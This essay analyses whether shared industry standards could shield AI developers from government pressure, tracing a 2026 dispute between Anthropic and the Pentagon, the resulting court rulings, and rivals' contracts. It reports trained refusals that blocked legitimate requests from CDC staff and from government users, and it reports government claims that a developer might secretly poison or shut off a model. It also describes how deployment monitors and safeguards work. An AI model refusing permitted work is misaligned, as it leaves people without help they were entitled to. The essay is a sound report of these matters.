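# Can industry-wide safety standards protect AI developers from government pressure over use restrictions?

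## The question and the terms it needs

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They sell those models with use restrictions, which are rules, usually in a contract or usage policy, that forbid certain uses. Sometimes a government customer wants a use that the developer forbids. The government can bargain like any other customer, but it can also punish the developer, and it can often get a comparable model from a rival that accepts the use. In 2026 the United States government tried all three with Anthropic, which would not let the Pentagon use its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans.

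The Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, concluded from that dispute that a competitor willing to accommodate the government can immediately undercut a company that insists on use restrictions. It called for legal frameworks that would protect such companies from retaliation and discourage companies from giving in. But that protection would have to come from the same government that retaliates, or at least from another branch of it.

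Companies could instead try to protect each other with a shared standard, meaning a rule that several competitors adopt together, with or without a body to enforce it. If every leading developer kept the same restriction, the government could not turn to a more accommodating rival. But members can leave a standard, officials can pressure them one at a time, and antitrust law may treat a joint refusal to sell as a cartel. So it is unclear whether a shared standard would make use restrictions easier to keep or weaken them.

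### Where a restriction sits

An AI developer can restrict how its model is used in three ways. The clearest public description of them is in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, an August 2026 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. (The Pentagon has been called the Department of War since September 2025.) Judge Rita Lin described three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude: Anthropic trains the model to follow certain values, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene, and has customers agree to a usage policy.

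A restriction trained into a model applies wherever the model is used. Anthropic has made Claude unable to help build biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, according to the federal appeals court in Washington in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Cir. 2026), and it also trains Claude on a "constitution", a written set of principles. Removing such a restriction is slow because nobody can patch a Claude model like ordinary software; Anthropic has to train a replacement. Trained restrictions can also block legitimate requests. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, who have good reason to ask about dangerous germs.

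Live safeguards depend on who runs the system. On Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, a monitor records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot interrupt anything. Most live safeguards disappear once the model runs on the customer's own network.

Lin called the usage policy for the military "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic relied on the department to comply because it had no technical means of enforcing the policy, could not directly see what the department did with the model, and could not alter or shut down a model after delivery.

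This is the easiest kind of restriction to remove under pressure, because doing so takes only a signature. Nobody has to retrain or retest the model, and it works just as well without the restriction. The clause is also an obvious target because it states plainly what the customer may not do. When the department asked Anthropic in the fall of 2025 to drop all its usage restrictions, the company gave up most of them and kept two.

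If developers moved their bans from the contract into the model's training, the bans would be harder to sign away, but the government would have a stronger complaint. The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon partly because Anthropic encodes restrictions into Claude, and because these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. When a model might refuse a request in the middle of an operation, an official can present the restriction as a defect rather than an annoying contract term.

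### What a government can do about it

The mildest pressure a government can apply is substitution, or buying from another vendor. A supplier has little ground to complain about this. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims but still said that the Department of War was free to choose its AI vendor. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised the same concerns. A shared standard bears most directly on substitution because it works by removing the alternatives.

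A government can also write its condition into every contract. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that any department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, regardless of the developer's own policy. The clause ends case-by-case bargaining and is in effect a shared standard written by the buyer. How much it permits depends on how well the law has kept up with what AI can do. The Internet Governance Project points out that US authorities may legally buy location data, browsing histories and financial records and use AI to combine them, which can amount to lawful mass surveillance.

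The next form of pressure is the informal threat, in which an official tells a company, in a meeting, letter or public post, what will happen if it does not comply. A threat takes little effort, and if it works, the official never has to take a formal step that the company could challenge in court.

Exclusion is more serious. A supply chain risk designation is a finding that shuts a supplier out of certain federal systems on national security grounds, and two statutes allow it. Under the older one, from 2010, the danger must come from "an adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a national security system. In the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, Congress instead wrote "any person" and added "otherwise manipulate" to the list of things that person might do. The D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion under the 2018 act. The majority judged the supplier by its actions,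 regardless of its motives, as CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, explained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, warned that on this reading a contractor becomes a risk if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department finds unreasonable.

If she is right about what the ruling implies, a department can legally exclude a company for its use restriction alone, no matter how many other companies have the same one. Any protection from sharing the restriction would be practical, because a department that excluded every leading developer would have nobody left to buy from.

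Legal compulsion is at the top of the scale. Hegseth had the Defense Production Act of 1950 in mind when he warned that he might declare Anthropic essential to national security and make it supply Claude without restrictions. He raised the supply chain designation at the same meeting, and Lin noted that the two contradict each other, since one treats the company as indispensable and the other as a danger. A shared standard offers no obvious defence against compulsion and may even make it more likely, because a government has more reason to compel a company if it cannot find a willing seller.

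"State coercion" here means threats or penalties, beyond declining to buy, that are meant to make a company change its terms. This excludes substitution and, at least formally, standard contract clauses, although a clause from a very large buyer can feel much like coercion to the seller. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California drew a similar line between a government's contractual power, such as ending a contract or declining to award one, and its sovereign power. In the court's view, the government went well beyond its contractual power when it barred Anthropic from all federal agencies, told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company, and made a public example of it.

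### Persuading and coercing

US officials may argue with a company as hard as they like, but the First Amendment limits how far they may threaten it. The leading case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), described in the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan*. A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors notices of publications it considered objectionable. The commission had no power to impose legal penalties, but distributors took the notices as threats. The Supreme Court found that reasonable, and held that their compliance was not voluntary and that the state had violated the First Amendment.

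Sixty-one years later, in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same principle to an official with real powers. Maria Vullo ran the New York agency that regulates insurers and banks. The National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged in its complaint that she told executives at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that her agency would take less interest in unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's agreed to scale back that business. Vullo also sent letters encouraging the firms she regulated to review their ties with the NRA.

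The Court unanimously held that these allegations, if true, described a violation. A plaintiff must show conduct that a listener could reasonably understand, in context, as a threat of adverse government action made to punish or suppress speech. An offer of leniency can also qualify. Vullo's conduct was not excused because she targeted business relationships rather than speech itself.

The line between persuasion and coercion is still hard to find in practice. The Congressional Research Service describes a four-part test, used by several appeals courts, that considers the official's choice of words and tone, whether the official has regulatory authority, whether the listener perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences. Lower courts still struggle with the principle even after *Vullo*, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. A plaintiff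 who proves a violation can also be denied damages. The appeals court had held that Vullo was immune from damages even if there was a violation, because the law was not clearly established when she acted, and the Supreme Court agreed to hear only whether there was a violation.

A bigger gap for AI developers is that both cases protect speech, while a use restriction is a term of sale. Lin addressed this by treating Anthropic's public explanation of its red lines as speech on a matter of public concern, and found that the government had punished the company for it. A month later the D.C. Circuit, reviewing the exclusion under the 2018 act, saw no First Amendment problem. In its view, the department had acted because the company refused a contract term the department deemed essential, not because of the company's opinions about AI regulation. In October 2026 Anthropic asked the full appeals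 court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending as of November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The Constitution currently gives more protection to a company's argument for a use restriction than to the restriction itself. I expect the same to hold for a shared standard. Publishing one is speech, but refusing to sell on any other terms is a commercial decision, and an agreement among competitors to refuse may raise antitrust concerns.

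### Codes that satisfy a government and codes that refuse it

Industries have written shared codes for a long time, but many of these may be poor precedents because they began as pre-emptive self-regulation, in which an industry adopts a code so that the government will not legislate. In those cases the government wants restraint, and the industry satisfies it by adding restrictions.

A code to protect AI use restrictions would instead have to be a refusing code, whose members keep a restriction the government dislikes even after it asks them to drop it. Under a satisfying code, a company that breaks the rules brings legislation closer for all the others, so they have a reason to make it comply. Under a refusing code, a company that breaks the rules gets the contract that the others turned down. Because government pressure strengthens a satisfying code but weakens a refusing one, the long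 life of the former is weak evidence that the latter would last, though it can still show something about how companies police each other and how rules erode.

The two kinds can overlap. Legislators may want more restraint from an industry while a ministry wants less, so the same document can meet the legislators' demand and conflict with the ministry's. Governments also change their minds. The Pentagon worked with Anthropic under its restrictions for about two years, and gave the company a top secret facility clearance, before deciding the restrictions were intolerable.

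A code has a protective effect if it reduces the harm a company suffers for keeping its restrictions under pressure. This is a matter of degree, since a company can always hold out alone if it is willing to accept the harm, and measuring it means guessing what the company would have suffered without the code. Hollowing out means that a standard keeps its name while its requirements shrink or go unenforced. It can also happen to a single contract. The Internet Governance Project recounts Anthropic's complaint that the Pentagon's compromise wording came with legal language that would let the government set the safeguards aside at will.

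Four questions, put to each case in turn, keep these things apart:

1. What did the state want? If it wanted restraint, the case concerns a satisfying code, and it cannot show that a refusal would have held.
2. Could it go elsewhere? A government that can buy the same thing from a company outside the code, or make it itself, has no need to break the code.
3. Who enforced the code? The enforcer might be the members, a trade body, a licensing board, or the state. Where there is none, everything rests on each company's goodwill at the moment when defecting pays best.
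4. What became of the rules? A code can hold, collapse or hollow out, and to tell the first from the last one has to look at what members actually had to do, year by year, and at what happened to those who did not do it.

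## Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026: one developer refuses

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, on looser terms than ordinary customers get. By January 2026, the usage policy for the military allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The policy had always banned lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

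The relationship grew despite these bans. The department's counterintelligence agency spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting it top secret clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. In August the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, arranged to offer Claude Gov to all three branches.

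### Negotiation and ultimatum

The dispute began that fall, over a plan to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted permission for all lawful uses, for itself and for its contractors and subcontractors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, began arguing by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, on December 4, and they traded draft contract language until March 4. Amodei offered more than once to help the department move to another vendor if it preferred one.

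Amodei gave different reasons for the two bans Anthropic kept. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that existing law does not address what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The difference matters if other developers are to adopt the same bans. The weapons objection weakens as models improve, and engineers at rival companies could reasonably disagree about when it no longer applies. Much of the surveillance objection would still apply to a better model, because it concerns a gap in the law.

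Hegseth's "any lawful use" memorandum of January 9 made the department's request general policy. Both sides also argued their case publicly. Amodei published a long essay that month calling for hard limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons in democracies, and in February he discussed the subject with the *New York Times*. News reports quoted Hegseth saying that the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

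The two met on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he said the department had many other vendors, which had "never raised" such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act. This account comes from Anthropic's head of policy, who attended the meeting, and the government does not dispute it.

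Hegseth's remark about other vendors shows a buyer relying on substitutes, and he could not have made it if two or three of those vendors had raised the same concerns. But a buyer with plenty of equally good alternatives has little reason to threaten anyone. Either Claude was harder to replace than Hegseth let on, or he wanted the other vendors to see the consequences of refusing, and there is evidence for both.

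### The threat to compel

The Defense Production Act lets the president require a company to accept contracts he considers necessary for national defence and fill them before its other orders. Wilful refusal is a crime. Officials mostly use this power to get ahead of other customers for products the company already makes.

Whether they could use it to strip restrictions from a model depends on whether those restrictions are built into the model or only written into the contract. Anthropic's two bans were only contract terms, so it could have supplied the same model without them. The company could have answered that its usage policy was part of its normal terms. The Commerce Department's rules for priority orders generally allow a company to reject a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, or an order for something it does not supply. But Commerce can direct otherwise, and the government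 could reply that Anthropic had already waived many of its usual terms for the military.

The Defense Production Act would be harder to use against a restriction trained into the model, because an order to train a replacement looks more like commissioning a new product than getting priority access to an existing one. Hegseth chose to exclude Anthropic instead, so Judge Lin never had to decide how far the act extends.

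The threat helped Anthropic in court, where Lin took the conflict between the threat and the designation as a sign that Hegseth did not really fear sabotage. The two threats make more sense as bargaining, because both would hurt Anthropic and it could avoid both by signing.

### February 27 to March 6

Amodei refused on February 26. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said the company could not "in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted.

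At 3:47 the next afternoon, before the deadline, President Donald Trump posted on Truth Social that he was ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave departments that relied on it six months to phase it out, and threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any commercial business with the company. As worded, the ban applied even to an army boot supplier that used Claude to answer customers' emails.

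Agencies obeyed within hours. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its AI service, the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, and State Department officials told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal the same day.

The paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memorandum dated Monday, March 2. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and on March 4 Anthropic received notice that it was excluded under both the 2010 and 2018 statutes. That morning Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Lin dates this order to March 5, while the D.C. Circuit dates it to March 6, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply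 Label* (2026).

### What the refusal cost Anthropic

Much of the damage came through other companies. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about how working with it might affect them, and investors raised similar concerns. Several law firms suggested that military contractors reconsider their relationships with Anthropic. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a rival's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence.

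Anthropic estimated that full enforcement would eliminate between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients tied to the department, and would cost it several billion dollars in 2026. That loss is at least ten times the most it could have earned from the July 2025 agreement. The contract, which a company would normally weigh against the value of keeping a restriction, was therefore a small part of what Anthropic stood to lose.

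Anthropic avoided most of this loss because the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the 2010-act designation on March 26. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue and valuation rose in the following months. Lin gave this little weight, since the company was by then under the court's protection. But that protection did not cover the exclusion under the 2018 act, which stayed in force while Anthropic grew. This suggests that the company could survive losing the Pentagon's business and that the wider boycott was the real danger.

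The pressure on contractors returned when the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion in September. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Cautious contractors may drop a supplier well before the law requires them to.

Parts of the government, meanwhile, still wanted Anthropic's models, so Claude was evidently not as easy to replace as Hegseth had suggested. In April the company announced Mythos, a new model it was deploying for defensive cybersecurity. Amodei discussed working together on it with senior White House officials on April 17, and according to news reports the National Security Agency and NASA started deploying it around then. The government did not explain to Lin why it would seek such help from a company it considered an intolerable security risk.

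### The government's case

Commanders plan operations around tools that have to work when needed, and the department argued that it could not count on one whose maker reserved a say over its use. Michael wrote that Anthropic's leaders told him on December 4 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its red lines. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive later questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Press reports that Anthropic submitted to the D.C. Circuit identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3.

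Anthropic suggested that the episode came from a misunderstanding, and before the designation Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use. Lin also found no evidence that Anthropic had wanted any role in operations beyond its usage policy. The complaint about the phone call is still fair, because having to call a software company for permission in the middle of an operation is a problem for an officer even if the company always says yes.

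The opacity of AI models adds to this. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May 19 hearing, D.C. Circuit Judges Neomi Rao and Gregory Katsas both raised the problem, with Rao calling Claude "a fundamental black box" and Katsas saying it might not work in the ways the government wants. If the department cannot fully inspect a model, it has to place some trust in the company that trained it.

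Hegseth also argued that Congress and the president should set the limits on military force and surveillance, because they answer to voters and Amodei does not. He accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over the military's operational decisions. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, was more measured. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a mission-critical vendor keeps control over lawful military uses.

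The objection that voters did not choose AI developers to limit what the government can do becomes stronger as more developers adopt the same restriction. When one company refuses, elected officials can still do what the law allows by buying from someone else. If every leading developer refused, a handful of executives would in effect be blocking something the law allows. Developers could answer that no company has to sell to the government and that the law has not caught up with what AI can do, but neither answer fully meets the objection.

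The government's technical case proved weak. On March 17 Michael warned in a court declaration that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. Anthropic replied that it cannot access a model after delivering it, and the government produced no evidence to the contrary. A week later Michael dropped the claim and wrote only about future updates. By the summer the government was arguing that Anthropic might secretly poison a new version, although the department and its cloud providers test each version before they use it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black box model.

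The department's remaining claim was that it no longer trusted Anthropic. That is a good reason to stop buying Claude, but it hardly justifies forbidding contractors to do unrelated business with the company. The government admitted in court that Hegseth had no legal authority to order such a ban.

A harder, intermediate case involved products that contractors sold to the department with Claude built in. The department could not get rid of Claude in these products just by letting its own contracts lapse. Lin replied that ordinary procurement rules already deal with risky subcontractors, and that Michael's memorandum had not mentioned the problem.

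### Two statutes and two courts

Anthropic had to sue in two places because Hegseth had used two statutes. One of them, section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, dates from 2010 and lets him keep a supplier out of national security systems, such as those for intelligence or the command of forces. It gives him no power over other agencies or contractors' unrelated business. He must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and tell Congress which ones he considered.

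Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the 2018 act, lets an agency bar a supplier from its contracts and subcontracts after a similar written finding. The agency must normally give the supplier notice and a chance to respond first, but it can postpone both for an urgent national security reason. Only the D.C. Circuit can review the exclusion.

Both were unusual tools for a contract dispute. Lawfare, a national security law publication, called the designation under section 3252 unprecedented. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, noted that the department had turned to the rarely used 2018 act instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

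Anthropic filed both cases on March 9. Lin's March injunction covered only the measures before her. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 act while it considered the case. The court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

### Judge Lin's ruling

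Lin issued her final judgment on August 27. She held that section 3252 covers covert acts such as planting malicious code, not openly insisting on a contract term. Michael had reasoned that restrictive terms amount to an operational veto and that a veto is a supply chain risk. In Lin's view, asking probing questions or bargaining stubbornly does not make a vendor a potential adversary of the United States.

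The process was also defective. Hegseth declared that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. The department's rules call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract, and finished it one business day after Hegseth publicly announced the result. Lin concluded that the official reasons looked like a pretext.

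To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government contested the motive. Lin pointed to the post in which Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and ideology, and to the memorandum in which Michael treated the company's hostility in the press as increasing the risk. Nobody in the department had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

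The government replied that it would have reached the same conclusion even if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin was unpersuaded, because the department had worked under the restrictions for two years without complaint. The government had also said that it feared secret tampering whatever the contract allowed, so by its own account, signing would not have protected Anthropic either.

She also found that the government had violated due process. It had labelled Anthropic an adversary and taken away its right to compete for federal work, and without an emergency, the government had to hear from the company first. A hearing might have helped, since Anthropic could have explained that it had no remote access to the military's models.

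Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. On its other claims, Lin set aside Hegseth's directive and the designation, and she approved an injunction that still lets agencies end their contracts lawfully. The government had already appealed her March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, where both sides agreed to wait for the D.C. Circuit to rule.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

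On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one against Anthropic, with Katsas writing for himself and Rao. Bot Mutiny reports that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the 2010 statute but considered the 2018 definition broader.

Much depended on how the majority defined two verbs. CCIA explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. On those definitions, a developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks manipulates the product to deny a function, even if its intentions are good.

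Katsas also responded to the point that Anthropic cannot access a model after delivery. He argued that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department cannot keep using systems "trapped in amber". Lin had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same facts, reasoning that the department decides when to install a new version, so it can test one and turn it down. Katsas has a point, because models improve so quickly that a military that declines new versions soon falls behind, which makes its right to refuse an update less useful than it looks.

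Anthropic argued that the department should have tried something less drastic. The majority accepted that Hegseth could prefer a clean break to the delay and expense of examining every contractor's use of Claude. It also held that any failure to give advance notice had done no harm. The department sent its supporting material on March 19, Anthropic responded, and on June 3 Hegseth refused to reconsider.

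Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, argued that "manipulate" covers only acts that are intentionally subversive and deceptive. She relied on the legislative history and on neighbouring terms in the statute, which include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". On her reading, the word does not cover a contractor that honestly and openly enforces a restriction the government dislikes. She would have held that Anthropic was not a supply chain risk under the act.

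Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe different threats. Henderson's reading fits the law's purpose better. The change from "an adversary" to "any person" in the 2018 act counts against her reading, though Congress may have wanted only to cover saboteurs without foreign ties.

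On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same judges or the full court, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case. It pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and the exclusion remains in effect in the meantime.

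### If other developers had refused too

Under Lin's reading of the 2010 statute, an openly stated contract term is not sabotage, whether one company insists on it or many do. A shared standard would therefore give its members no more protection under that law than each already had.

Her retaliation ruling is less simple because it relied on a contrast. Claude was no riskier than other models, so Anthropic's questions and public criticism were what set it apart. If five developers refused the same term and Hegseth punished only the most outspoken, that company would have an even better case than Anthropic had. If he excluded all five, including some that had said nothing publicly, he could plausibly answer that he objected to their refusal and not to anyone's opinions. Developers who wanted First Amendment protection would have to argue publicly for their standard as well as sign it, and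 they would still need evidence that their public arguments provoked him.

Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a published standard might even help a secretary who wanted to exclude all five members, since it would be written proof that they meant to enforce their restrictions. But replacing them all would be difficult. Hegseth allowed up to six months to replace one vendor, even though he had others. A secretary who excluded every leading developer would also have to state in writing that this was necessary to protect national security. Judges who defer to him on national security might accept that claim, but his own generals might not. A court also could not easily describe the damage as one company's contained financial loss, as the D.C. Circuit did in April.

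Anthropic had some of this protection on its own, because officials wanted Mythos and could not simply order an equivalent from another developer. But a technical lead protects a company only until a rival catches up. Protection from a shared standard could last longer if the standard covered every developer whose model the department would accept as a replacement.

Getting those developers to join is harder after September 2026. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. A rival considering refusal would now also face a court decision upholding Anthropic's exclusion. A competitor might also take the contract, since both courts left the government free to buy elsewhere.

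## OpenAI, Google, xAI and others: rivals accept the Pentagon's terms

Three competitors accepted the "any lawful use" standard that Anthropic refused. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had agreed by February 23, four days before Hegseth's deadline. OpenAI signed on the day of the deadline, and Google signed two months later. OpenAI and Google said they also opposed mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The leading developers therefore had similar red lines when the Pentagon pressed them, but they had never agreed to refuse contracts that left those limits out.

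### Earlier retreats

OpenAI and Google had both started with broader bans. In January 2024 OpenAI deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policies, and a week later reports emerged that it was working on software for the Pentagon, according to Fortune (2024). Google published principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance in 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. It withdrew that pledge in February 2025.

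Nothing suggests that the government threatened either company. Each had written its own rule and could change it without anyone's approval, and the growing military market was probably enough reason to do so.

In July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office announced agreements of the same size with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of these contracts and their amendments, obtained through a lawsuit. It reports that all four companies promised the military their best models, briefings on what future models might do, and forecasts of the dangers. So by February 2026, Hegseth could turn to three of Anthropic's rivals that had spent seven months adapting their models to military work.

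### xAI and OpenAI sign

xAI accepted "all lawful use" for classified systems, where Claude had until then been the only model available, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). The company has published no restrictions of its own for this work. Defence officials admitted that replacing Claude would be very difficult, and it was unclear whether xAI's model, Grok, could do it. The Pentagon therefore sped up its talks with Google and OpenAI, and officials insisted that both would have to accept the same standard. One source described OpenAI as "not close" to a deal. It signed four days later, in what its chief executive, Sam Altman, called a "definitely rushed" agreement.

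The next day OpenAI published parts of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which listed three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract permits "all lawful purposes" and adds limits, most of which restate rules the department already had to follow. It bars OpenAI's model from directing autonomous weapons on its own only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

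Department policy is also easy to change. Rosen points out in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that the main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is an internal policy, not a statute. OpenAI says later changes would not loosen its contract because the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) took up that claim within days. The published wording gives it limited support. One sentence, on testing, cites the directive by its date, but the clause on human control has no date, and a court could easily read "applicable law" as the law in force when the military uses the model.

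The first published version of OpenAI's surveillance terms allowed monitoring of Americans' private information within existing law. That left open the loophole for data bought from brokers, which Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology described to Fortune (2026). On March 2, after widespread criticism, OpenAI announced an amendment that rules out deliberately tracking Americans, including with purchased data. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement.

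This is the most valuable limit in the published text because it appears to forbid something the law allows. But it covers only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking, so the department could argue that it does not apply to information about Americans gathered during another task. It also does not protect foreigners, though Rosen notes that Anthropic's terms did not either.

OpenAI puts more weight on its technical controls. The model runs only in the cloud, OpenAI operates and updates the software that screens requests, and engineers with security clearances work alongside the military. If this works as described, OpenAI can detect and block some forbidden uses, which Anthropic could not do once it had delivered Claude. The company also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself. That argument does not cover target selection, where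 a cloud model can draw up a list of targets and a person can approve it with little thought.

OpenAI can terminate the contract if the department breaks the terms. Duffy, in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, calls this the only means of enforcement and notes that Anthropic had also assumed it could walk away. After what happened to Anthropic, OpenAI has to expect that terminating the contract could harm it far more than the loss of the contract itself.

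Outsiders cannot check much of this. In March The Intercept (2026) complained that OpenAI had released only snippets of the contract. The version the outlet later obtained has a "System Oversight" section, which the government redacted completely. The documents released on xAI and Google contain no such section, but that proves little, because the government had not yet released their contracts for classified work.

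The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported that a released document describes OpenAI models for national security with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was the Pentagon's draft and that OpenAI rejected the phrase. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then retracted this and promised the correct one without giving a date. OpenAI's denial may well be true, but the corresponding passage in the February 27 contract is blacked out. Either way, the Pentagon wanted to loosen the model's trained behaviour as well as the contract.

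### Google's weaker terms

Google signed on April 27, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Outsiders' knowledge of the wording comes from The Information, a technology news site. The contract describes Google's system as "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. As The Decoder relayed, it also gives Google no right to "control or veto" what the government lawfully does. Saying what a product is intended for places no clear duty on the buyer, and legal experts thought these clauses had no force.

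Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it kept full discretion over its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal and called it "shameful". A Google spokesperson said that the company remained committed to a "private and public sector consensus" against both uses.

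OpenAI and Google kept Anthropic's red lines in name, but OpenAI tied most of its limits to existing law and Google reduced its limits to a statement of intent. Both companies weakened the red lines, which were not part of any formal standard.

After an internal ethics review, Google withdrew in February from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, Tom's Hardware reported, citing Bloomberg. The Pentagon still signed with Google two months later. A developer may find it easier to decline a project than to restrict how a customer uses a finished model, because declining doesn't give the developer a say in the customer's operations.

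### Eight companies and a completed switch

On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to deploy their AI on its secret and most highly classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection AI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Oracle joined within hours. Some companies were still settling the details, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

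The Pentagon has fewer leading models to choose from than the eight companies suggest, because several of them mainly supply cloud computing or chips. But Michael said the group also included providers of open-source AI. If one of these developers later refused to supply the Pentagon, it would have little power to withhold a model that customers can already download and run themselves.

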